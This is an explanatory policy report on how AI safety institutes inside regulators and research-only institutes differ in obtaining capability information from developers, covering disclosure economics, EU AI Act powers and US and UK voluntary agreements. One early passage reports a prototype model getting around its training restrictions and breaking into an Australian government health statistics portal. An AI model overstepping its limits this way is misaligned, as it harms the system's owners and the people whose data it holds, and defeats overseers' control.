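# AI safety bodies inside regulators and research-only AI safety bodies: how institutional design affects what governments learn about model capabilities

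## The two kinds of body and the information they need

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to one.

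Most of these institutes are research-only bodies. They test and study models, but they can only ask for access, and a developer (a company that trains advanced models) may decline without penalty. The European Union's AI Office is instead a regulator-housed body, meaning a technical team inside an authority with powers to investigate and punish. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can demand information from developers and fine them. Both kinds of body exist to tell a government what the newest models can do, but they differ in how the government gets that information from developers.

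### Why governments ask and developers know

Capability information is anything that shows what a model can do, such as a test score, a session with the model itself, an account of how its filters work, or a report of something that went wrong. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It argued that a government cannot make good policy for a technology it does not understand, and that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

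Developers hold most of the remaining knowledge, partly because nobody can infer a model's abilities from its design. Variengien and Martinet (2024) pointed out in *AI Safety Institutes* that it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or what its upper limits are, and that connecting it to new tools can extend what it does. Its abilities have to be found by testing, and the developer has the model before anyone else. In 2023 the UK government observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the leading AI companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Developers also had no common standard for such tests. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what firms tell each other, so even developers lack a complete view of the industry.

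A developer can measure how well its model answers chemistry questions, but it may not know which answers would matter to a weapons programme. The government may know which answers would matter but have no model to test. This is one reason a developer might cooperate with an institute that cannot compel it to.

An Australian case from 2026 illustrates the gap. In June, a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the breach until September, when it sent a message to a generic inbox that is checked once a day. The damage seems to have been slight, as the model did not reach sensitive personal data, according to Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers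 to penalise companies* (2026). Still, the government had to learn of the breach from the developer, months after it happened.

### What a developer can hand over

A written test result is the easiest thing for a developer to give a government. It shows how the model scored on tests and under conditions that the developer chose, and a reader has little means of checking it. If the result leaks before release, rivals learn how strong the coming model is and where it is weak. A leak does much less harm once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

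Ordinary access lets the government's own testers send prompts to the model and read the answers, usually through the same programming interface that customers use. The model has the same safeguards that customers get. Access before customers can use the model is called pre-release access. It is valuable because it gives a government time to warn hospitals or banks about a new hacking ability before criminals have it. A leak at that stage would reveal to competitors what the developer plans to release and when.

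Ordinary access, however, doesn't show testers whether a model that refuses a question about pathogens knows the answer. Safeguards-off access, in which the developer disables the refusals or filters, lets testers see the underlying ability. They need to see it because attackers sometimes get around safeguards and can then use the model's full ability. In May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, said that developers "frequently" supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The harm from a leak of this access or its results goes well beyond lost sales. Stolen credentials would give a stranger an unguarded model, and leaked results could show a criminal which dangerous tasks the model does well.

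Variengien and Martinet draw two further distinctions that affect how much a tester learns. The first is between black-box access, which shows only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which also lets the tester inspect its internal workings. The second is between seeing the model before and after the tuning that shapes its final behaviour. At its most extensive, white-box access can include the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot get that copy back.

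Safeguard details are a different kind of secret, covering how the developer trained the model to refuse, what its filters detect and how it monitors users. With these details, testers can examine one component at a time instead of inferring its design from outside. The UK government planned to do this and to run full-scale simulated attacks. The same details would help an attacker evade the safeguard until the developer rebuilt it.

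Incident reports show what a model did when its controls failed, which a laboratory test may never reproduce. They also record a failure by the developer, so a leak can bring bad publicity, lost customers and perhaps lawsuits. Even without a leak, the developer may be fined if the government that receives the report has that power. One remedy is a firewall, a rule that stops information given to technical staff from being used for enforcement. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would make incident notification mandatory. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had said nothing about limits on how it could use what the reports disclose. However, a review that the government accepted on the same day recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses.

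The design of the body matters more to some of these risks than to others. With model weights and safeguard details, the developer mainly fears thieves and rivals, so it should care more about the recipient's security than about its legal powers. Weights would be safer with a well-guarded regulator than with a careless institute. With incident reports and embarrassing test results, the developer has reason to fear the recipient itself. If the choice between a research-only body and one inside a regulator affects how candid developers are, the effect should be largest for these reports and results.

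### Three bodies, two designs

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the model for the research-only design. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it would exchange information voluntarily, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It is large for a body of its kind, and now lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, pre-release access to leading models and "privileged access" to how companies develop them.

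CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the same design but a different brief. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its stated priorities are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which could complicate cooperation with a regulator in Brussels.

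The EU AI Office is the main example of an AI safety body inside a regulator. Its powers over developers of general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The organisation chart in the European Commission's *European AI Office* shows an "AI Safety" unit beside a "Regulation and Compliance" unit. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the arrangement as a direct link between technical evaluation and enforcement. The office had a fairly small staff of 145 in July 2026, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to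 a Commission official cited in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Other countries have mostly followed the British example. Japan and Australia changed their plans in 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that Japan's revised plan relies on closer cooperation with developers and foreign agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a plan under which Australia's existing institute would test models and a new regulator would punish breaches. The table's entries for the other five countries date from 2024 and 2025 and describe how those efforts began, so much may have changed since.

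| Country | Body and host | Power to compel developers | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, at the Information-technology Promotion Agency under the economy ministry | None in 2024 | July 2026: Cabinet approves a plan to expand it substantially (Jiji Press) |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None of its own announced; the planned regulator would enforce | November 2026: government plans to have it assess models, with no draft law yet (Piper Alderman) |
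| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body with a new role | None in 2024 | October 2024: doing research, with few published details (Araujo and colleagues) |
| Canada | National institute with C$50 million | None in 2024 | October 2024: announced, with no public updates (Araujo and colleagues) |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | None in 2024 | October 2024: evaluations alongside a strong emphasis on innovation (Araujo and colleagues) |
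| South Korea | Not among the seven jurisdictions with an institute in October 2024 | Not applicable in 2024 | May 2024: signs the declaration behind the international network (Araujo and colleagues) |
| India | National institute | Such institutes generally lack it | 2025: part of an emerging second wave (Kore and Dhawan) |

### Five features inside one word

Deciding where to house an institute combines at least five choices that people discuss as one: whether the body can compel developers to hand things over, whether it has a duty to enforce rules against them, what confidentiality rules bind its staff, who appoints and funds it, and whether it is free to publish what it finds.

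The power to compel and the duty to enforce are separate features, although the EU AI Office has both and UK AISI and CAISSI have neither. The Australian plan would separate them. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, the institute would carry it out, and a separate regulator would impose the penalties. If Parliament passes something like this, the institute's testers will have access that developers cannot refuse, without having to impose penalties themselves.

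A body without regulatory powers does not necessarily keep what it learns confidential. The UK founding paper lists regulators among those with whom UK AISI will share its findings where appropriate. A developer that gives UK AISI an awkward result therefore needs a further promise, in a contract or a law, to be sure the result will stay there. A regulator with a strict firewall could in principle offer more protection than a research institute with a loose sharing policy.

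The research-only label is most misleading about independence, which depends on appointments, money and publication. CAISSI cannot fine anybody, yet two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The former officials spoke anonymously, and neither article offers evidence that anyone altered a finding. Critics fear that findings could be altered in deference to the technology industry, while other observers think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The episode does show that a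 body with no regulatory role can still depend heavily on politicians.

UK AISI is also part of a ministry, and it counts "backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office, among its resources. That backing may well help it obtain models, but losing it could weaken the institute. A body inside a regulator can have competing interests too. The EU AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to build and adopt more AI and has given the office part of that job.

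Comparing the London and Brussels bodies is complicated because they differ in technical staff, relations with developers and political sponsors as well as in legal power. CAISSI shares UK AISI's design but has about one-eighth of its budget, according to the Associated Press. If one body learns more than another about a given model, compulsory power is only one of several possible explanations.

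### Where the question came from

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues asked how information about model capabilities would flow between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator. They raised the question while discussing whether national institutes should divide the work of testing among themselves. A developer might give a research institute access to its model with the safeguards off, on the understanding that the results will be used for research. The institute could not then simply forward those results to a partner that has the power to fine the developer. Variengien and Martinet had made a similar point in July, warning that differences in legal mandate could keep institutes from sharing data freely. Araujo and colleagues tentatively suggested an international network with tiers of membership, but otherwise left the question open.

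Araujo and colleagues' wider aim was to describe a new type of institution. They found that the "first wave" of institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, shared three traits: they were technical government bodies, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The researchers thought the lack of powers spared the institutes the procedures required for legally binding decisions, kept them small and quick, and lowered the political stakes of their work. In their view, it also helped the institutes work with developers, whose models they needed access to before release. Araujo and colleagues judged it "quite likely" that most jurisdictions would do better not to give their institutes a regulatory role.

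The brief also gives the case for combining technical experts and regulatory powers in one agency. Such an agency could write rules that are technically sounder and better suited to how the industry works, and it might find it easier to involve outside experts. A separate institute that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. That invites capture, in which a public body serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Some critics cited in the brief add that a comfortable voluntary relationship may make a government less willing to regulate effectively.

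Araujo and colleagues suggest in their brief that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused might face stronger enforcement later. If so, research-only bodies have always drawn some of their leverage from the prospect of regulation, in addition to companies' goodwill. Companies might then find it easier to decline requests from an institute whose government had permanently ruled out such regulation.

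The brief argues from institutional design and early impressions because there was almost no record to draw on. When it was written, the US institute had about a dozen staff and had published no full account of its evaluations, and the AI Office would not have the power to fine developers for almost two years.

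## What theory predicts about telling a body that can punish

Araujo and colleagues had few records to test their argument against in 2024, but economists had studied the same problem in other settings for decades. A factory owner who finds an illegal leak, or a seller who knows of a fault, must also decide whether to tell someone who may act on the information. Most of this work uses simple mathematical models, and how far the conclusions apply to AI depends on the models' assumptions.

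### A developer's choice to report

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model can help plan a serious cyberattack and that the filters don't stop it. The developer can report this to a government body or keep quiet. Reporting brings a benefit, B, such as expert help with the filters or goodwill that will be useful later. But with probability q the government intervenes, perhaps by delaying the release or ordering changes, and the developer loses L. On average, reporting is worth B − qL.

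A developer that keeps quiet gives up the benefit and avoids the intervention. With probability d, though, the body discovers the silence and imposes a penalty, F, so silence is worth −dF on average. A developer that cares only about these averages will report when

B − qL > −dF

In an invented example, B is 2 and L is 10, in any unit of money. A research-only body can't order anything, but ministers might still act on what it tells them, so q is 0.1 rather than 0. Reporting is worth 2 − (0.1 × 10) = 1. Silence carries no penalty and is worth 0, so the developer reports.

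For a body inside a regulator, let q be 0.6. Reporting is now worth 2 − 6 = −4, so the developer reports only if the expected penalty for not reporting, dF, exceeds 4. If the regulator discovers one in ten failures to report, the penalty has to exceed 40. If it discovers four in ten, a penalty just above 10 is enough.

Technical skill can therefore replace large fines. A regulator whose staff can find the dangerous ability themselves needs only a quarter of the penalty that a less skilled one needs. This is useful because the law caps the fines that authorities such as the European Commission can impose, and a government may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on a company it wants to keep. A research-only body has no penalty for d to multiply, but skilled testers give better advice, which raises B.

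Whether a developer reports also depends on L, the loss from an intervention. With B still at 2, the same formula gives the largest L that a developer will risk by reporting to each kind of body.

| Body | q | d | F | Developer reports if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only | 0.1 | any | 0 | 20 |
| Regulator, no penalty for silence | 0.6 | any | 0 | 3.3 |
| Regulator, weak testers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
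| Regulator, strong testers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 30 |

With these numbers, a research-only body receives more reports than a regulator with weak testers, and a regulator with strong testers receives more than either. The extra reports are the ones a government would most want, since the worst findings tend to provoke the most burdensome interventions. So the model supports the claim that developers tell more to a body that cannot punish them, but only for moderate findings and regulators with weak testers.

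A regulator that discovers a hidden finding will probably act on it as well as punish the developer for hiding it. If it intervenes with the same probability of 0.6, the penalty needs to exceed only 34 instead of 40, or 4 instead of 10. q stands for what the developer expects, whatever the institute's legal status. In the example, the developer stops reporting to the research-only body once q passes 0.2. If the institute may share findings with regulators, as UK AISI's founding paper allows, q could pass 0.2 without the institute gaining any powers of its own.

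### When silence counts as bad news

In the argument so far, silence hurts the developer only if somebody uncovers it. Two economists argued in 1981 that silence can be harmful in itself. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number of apples but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six for the same reason. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he tells the whole truth, even if he has no competitors.

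Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and noted that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The firm can withhold any piece of its data but cannot falsify it. If the regulator assumes the worst about anything withheld, the firm does best to disclose everything. Applied to AI, an institute could get full disclosure without penalties by assuming that a model with no published biology results had done alarmingly well on the biology tests.

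The argument requires that the speaker's statements be true and easy to check, that the listener know the speaker has the information, and that the listener control something the speaker wants. Developers only partly meet the first condition. An institute with access to a model can rerun a test, but it can't easily check a description of an incident inside the company. Regulators fit the third condition better than research-only institutes do. A regulator may be able to delay an untested model, much as Grossman's buyer can pay less for an unlabelled box. A research-only institute can voice its suspicions to ministers or the public, but whether that hurts the developer depends on who listens.

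The condition about knowledge causes the most trouble. Milgrom acknowledged that his result holds only if the listener can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying cases in which nobody could verify how much data the firm held, but did not pursue them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, his answer is that a silent seller may have nothing to disclose, so sellers with bad news can hide among those with no news.

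Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test gives a danger score from 0 to 10, every score is equally likely, and the developer wants the institute's estimate to be as low as possible. If the institute thinks there is an even chance that the developer ran the test, the developer reports scores up to about 5.9 and hides the rest. If the institute hears nothing, it estimates a score of about 5.9, not much above the average of 5. Even if the institute is 90 percent sure that the developer ran the test, the developer hides any score above about 7.6, which is almost a quarter of the range, and it reports every score only when the institute is certain.

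AI developers are often in this position. Without a common standard for dangerous-capability tests, outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run. Tests can also be inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test occasionally produces no clear result, so a seller who knows his product is poor can stay silent and let buyers suppose the test was inconclusive. A developer could do the same when a low score might reflect either a weak model or a badly designed test.

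Milgrom also examined a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, which lets the seller report only the most favourable ones. This seems a realistic danger for a small institute with a few weeks before a release, since a developer could supply a long and accurate report that leaves out the awkward results. More staff would help, as would a fixed list of tests that every developer has to report on. Developers could then no longer excuse a gap by saying that nobody ran the test, though making them follow the list might require compulsory power.

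### The incentive not to look

A duty to report bad results gives a company a reason not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) describe this as an undesirable side effect of disclosure rules for dangerous products. The rules give consumers warning of risks, but they also weaken a firm's incentive to research those risks.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyzes this problem for companies that check their own compliance with pollution law. It begins with the brewer Coors, which carried out a costly review of its Colorado operations and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have discovered.

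In their model, a firm has to investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating makes the authority more likely to learn of the harm because it leaves behind documents and employees who know about the problem. In one example, the authority catches 30 percent of firms that have investigated and 15 percent of those that haven't. If the fine is high enough that firms that have investigated pay the full cost of the harm on average, those that haven't pay only half. Firms therefore investigate too little. An investigation may also reveal harms that would cost more to fix than the damage they cause, and finding those only increases the firm's chance of a fine.

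The same thing happens in the developer's choice described above. Under the regulator with strong testers and a penalty of 40, a developer with a bad result reports it and loses 4. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to report and loses nothing. If one test in four comes out badly, a developer that tests loses an average of 1, plus the price of the test. Raising the penalty for concealment from 40 to 400 makes no difference, because the developer would report a bad result anyway. With the research-only body, a bad result leaves the developer better off by 1, so it has no reason to avoid the test. This is probably a stronger argument for the research-only design than the fear of concealment, because high penalties can deter a developer from concealing results but don't give it a reason to test.

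How far the argument applies to AI depends on why developers test. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a firm left to itself would not investigate at all, because it doesn't care about the harm. That is too strong for AI developers, who need to know how well a model writes code or finds software flaws in order to sell it. Those tests also reveal much of what the model could do for an attacker. Tests of whether a model can help with pathogens or chemical weapons have less commercial use, so developers would have more reason to skip them. The assumption that investigating raises the risk of detection looks sound, because a test leaves logs and messages, and staff who saw the results may later talk.

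Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to compulsory disclosure. He found that sellers who may keep quiet spend too much acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose it benefits society. A seller who can use good results and withhold bad ones will pay for research that has no other value. On this view, some of the testing that a disclosure duty discourages would have been wasteful.

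However, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, pointed out that Shavell's result holds when buyer and seller know equally little before the investigation. If the owner already knows more, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and the paper's later version identifies conditions under which a voluntary rule does better. AI developers clearly know more than governments before a test begins, because they chose the training data and their staff have been using the model. They may have a fair idea of which tests would go badly, and they have the most reason to avoid those tests.

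Pfaff and Sanchirico's own remedy is heavier fines for firms that failed to investigate than for firms that did. An authority often can't observe how hard a firm looked, so they suggest using clues such as how the violation came to light. Of the firms the authority catches in their example, 70 percent of those that investigated are caught with the help of a revealing document, compared with 20 percent of those that didn't. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of firm pay the full harm on average. (The printed article gives one-third for the lower fine, but its own probabilities require one and a third.) They also propose an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. An AI regulator could use a similar rule against a developer that skipped an obvious test.

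A government can also run the missing test itself, which removes much of the advantage of not knowing the result. But a developer with something to fear can refuse to give a research-only body access to its model, so this works reliably only if the government has the power to demand the model, such as the power in the Australian plan.

### Leniency for those who report

Many authorities reduce penalties for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of self-reporting. The authority does not have to pay to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. If staying silent carries a 40 percent chance of a fine of 10, the expected fine is 4, so a certain fine of slightly less than 4 is enough to make reporting cheaper.

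Suppose the regulator promises the developer in the earlier example that it will treat reported problems more gently, so that L falls from 10 to 8. The net cost of reporting then falls from 4 to 2.8. The penalty for silence now needs to exceed 28 instead of 40 when the testers are weak, and 7 instead of 10 when they are strong.

Kaplow and Shavell's result assumes that people already know what they have done, as Pfaff and Sanchirico pointed out. A driver who has hit a parked car knows it, but a developer may need months of tests to learn what its model can do. Leniency should therefore work better for AI incidents that staff have already noticed than for abilities that nobody has looked for.

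Pfaff and Sanchirico also questioned how much an authority would save, since it would have to keep its inspectors even if every firm reported, because the threat of detection makes firms report. They warned that a firm might disclose its smaller violations to draw attention away from the serious ones. A steady flow of minor reports from a developer could therefore reflect either candour or an attempt to avoid closer inspection.

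A regulator can also forgive only part of L, because it can waive its own fine but can't prevent bad publicity or lost customers. Nor should it promise to let a dangerous model go on sale because the developer was honest about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy has a similar limit. A firm can escape the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the violation if it discovers the problem through systematic checks, reports it within 10 days, corrects it within 60 and meets several other conditions. The policy does not offer this for violations that caused or might cause serious harm. Similarly, a firewall for AI reports could protect the developer from punishment, but the government would still have to act on a grave finding.

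### Voluntary sharing under the threat of law

Developers may cooperate with a body that can't punish them because they expect something worse if they don't. Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that polluters join because a legislature might otherwise impose rules in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If a law would cost a polluter 10 and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the polluter would accept any agreement that prevents the law and costs less than 3. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the agreement must cost less than 0.5.

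The first AI safety institutes may have owed some of their access to the threat of legislation, as Araujo and colleagues suspected. The threat need not come from an institute's own government, because a developer that sells worldwide also has reason to show legislators in other countries that voluntary arrangements work.

None of this happens unless the threat is believable. Glachant (2004) studied agreements that aren't legally binding, with polluters who can lobby the legislature, which seems closer to the position of AI developers. He found that such agreements never achieve the best outcome for society but sometimes do better than the law the legislature would otherwise pass. A voluntary arrangement with an AI developer might therefore fall short of a well-designed law and still be better than the law a heavily lobbied parliament would pass.

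An industry-wide threat also tempts each firm to leave cooperation to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms would still take part to avoid an emissions tax on everyone. But the firms in their analysis share a single target, so a large cut by one can make up for a small cut by another. Information about AI models can't fill gaps in the same way, because a government that has thoroughly examined three developers' models may still know almost nothing about a fourth's. The fourth developer might benefit from the others' cooperation while keeping its own results to itself.

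### Separate regulators as a guard against capture

Lowering q makes developers more willing to talk, but a body that depends on their goodwill may become too close to them. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, considered officials who might make private deals with a firm, such as ignoring an embarrassing fact in return for a favour. They showed that dividing tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can limit the damage, because each official has less discretion to abuse and the regulators compete with one another.

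The result applies when officials make offers that the firm would accept whatever it had to hide. An official who doesn't yet know how dangerous a model is might make such an offer, but it is hard to say how often these deals would arise in AI. Capture can also happen without a deal. An overworked institute might accept a developer's test report because repeating the work would take months. A second body with the same staff shortage would probably accept it too.

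Laffont and Martimort's argument also requires each regulator to have its own means of monitoring. This conflicts with a common reason for separating an AI institute from an enforcer, which is to keep sensitive findings from the people who impose fines. If a strict firewall separates the two and the enforcer has no testers of its own, it can't tell when the institute has overlooked something. Giving both bodies testers would solve this, but few people have the necessary skills, and developers would have to answer similar questions twice.

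Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compared two regulators with one and found that with two, the firm profits less from its private information, but resources are used less efficiently. He attributed the existence of multiple regulators to governments' limited ability to commit to a policy. This limit could matter for AI, because a developer that hands over a finding under a promise of leniency needs to believe that the next government will honour the promise.

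### Predictions that records could test

If fear of punishment shapes what developers report, the same developer should volunteer more findings that are moderate but embarrassing about the same model to a research-only body than to a regulator with few testers. If the regulator received as many without demanding them, q would matter less than it does in the models. The same reasoning predicts that after the Commission's powers began in August 2026, developers gave the EU AI Office more of the information the law requires and volunteered less than before.

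The importance of detection is easier to examine. If detection matters, developers should be franker about abilities that government testers could discover themselves, such as hacking skills in a model already on sale, than about incidents known only inside the company. They should also become franker as an institute gains staff and access, even if fines stay the same. Raising fines without hiring testers should have a smaller effect, unless the fines are very large.

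If developers under a reporting duty are avoiding bad news, they can be expected to drop tests that have no commercial use and keep those that help sell the model. A list of the tests run and left out for successive models would show this pattern. If developers kept running weapons-related tests and reporting the bad results, that would suggest that the incentive to avoid testing is weak or that other motives outweigh it.

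The theory of legislative threats predicts that companies will give governments more voluntary access to their models when a law seems likely, and less when a government rules one out. Comparing the dates of access agreements and parliamentary bills could show this pattern, although a frightening advance in the models might also prompt both.

All of these comparisons miss findings that developers successfully hid, because those findings don't appear in any record. A regulator that receives few bad results may be dealing with safe models or with secretive developers. The most informative cases will be those where an independent test, leak or lawsuit later reveals what a developer knew, when it knew and whom it had told.

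## What laws and agreements let each body demand, keep secret and pass on

The rules that bind whoever receives a developer's report partly determine whether it leads to an order or a fine. The EU has put most of its rules in the AI Act and in later, more detailed measures. The UK and the US rely on voluntary agreements and general secrecy laws, and the US has added a presidential order on testing.

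### What each body can obtain

The Commission's main powers come from four articles of the AI Act, and its website gives their text as it stood in July 2026. *Article 91* lets it demand the documentation a developer has to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. In its request, the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose, what the developer must supply and by when, and the fines for misleading answers. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request if the panel needs information for its own work.

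*Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It may do so to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission has to connect each demand to one of these purposes, whereas UK AISI can ask a developer about anything that interests its scientists.

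The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lists what the Commission can ask for once it has grounds: source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can probably require access with safeguards off, because a filter that hid a model's knowledge of pathogens would seem to be such a constraint, though the regulation doesn't mention refusals or filters. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which is useful because a developer that reads a government's prompts can learn what the government is worried about.

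The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against capture, but it may count against some of the people who know the models best, since developers also pay outside testers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, already thought the pool of qualified independent evaluators was very small.

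The EU's powers are weakest before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Articles 91 and 92 don't give the Commission routine pre-release access, though it can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

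UK AISI has no statutory powers, so it gets such access by asking developers for it. The detailed terms of its tests appear to be private, and the agreements that the government publishes are more general. For example, the memorandum that the science ministry signed with OpenAI in July 2025 promises closer sharing of technical information with the institute. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, so a developer that went back on such a promise would lose goodwill but would not break the law. However, developers can consent to access that the AI Act may not cover, such as access to an unfinished model.

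The US position is similar. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so neither it nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Federal laboratories can also sign more formal cooperative research and development agreements for joint projects with companies. A statute protects the company's secrets under these agreements, but the company still chooses whether to sign.

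Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up another voluntary route for testing models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", which include critical-infrastructure firms chosen for early access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun.

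This lets the US government see a model well before the public does, but only if the developer takes part. It also brings in the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency rather than a regulator or research institute, as a recipient. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. A developer might instead worry because the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

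China has given AI safety oversight to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and made assessment a condition of launching some services. Under interim measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. During an inspection, they must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on the content a model generates, and a separate set of questions that the model should refuse.

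Chinese regulators therefore have access to models before launch, which the Commission lacks. But the standard mostly covers forbidden political content, discrimination and similar harms. A developer could probably satisfy it without revealing much about whether its model can attack a power grid. The measures also leave out models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, a gap similar to the one in the EU's definition.

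### From the first request to a fine

A case in Brussels that went all the way would run roughly as follows.

1. The AI Office may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its tests and safeguards. This is optional, and can also happen later.
2. The Commission sends a request for information under Article 91 and sets a deadline.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it consults the board and starts an evaluation. The Commission's decision specifies the kind of access it wants, the technical conditions and the time limit.
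4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
5. The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings.
6. The developer can see the documents behind the findings and gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
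7. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

The Commission can skip some of these steps. It can fine a developer for ignoring a request for documents, even if nobody ever evaluates the model. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

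*Article 101* sets a ceiling on fines of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same ceiling applies to every ground for a fine, including refusing information or access. The €15 million applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, while 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for developers that refuse information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower ceiling would have been a serious weakness, because a developer with a grave breach to hide could have refused access and paid the smaller fine.

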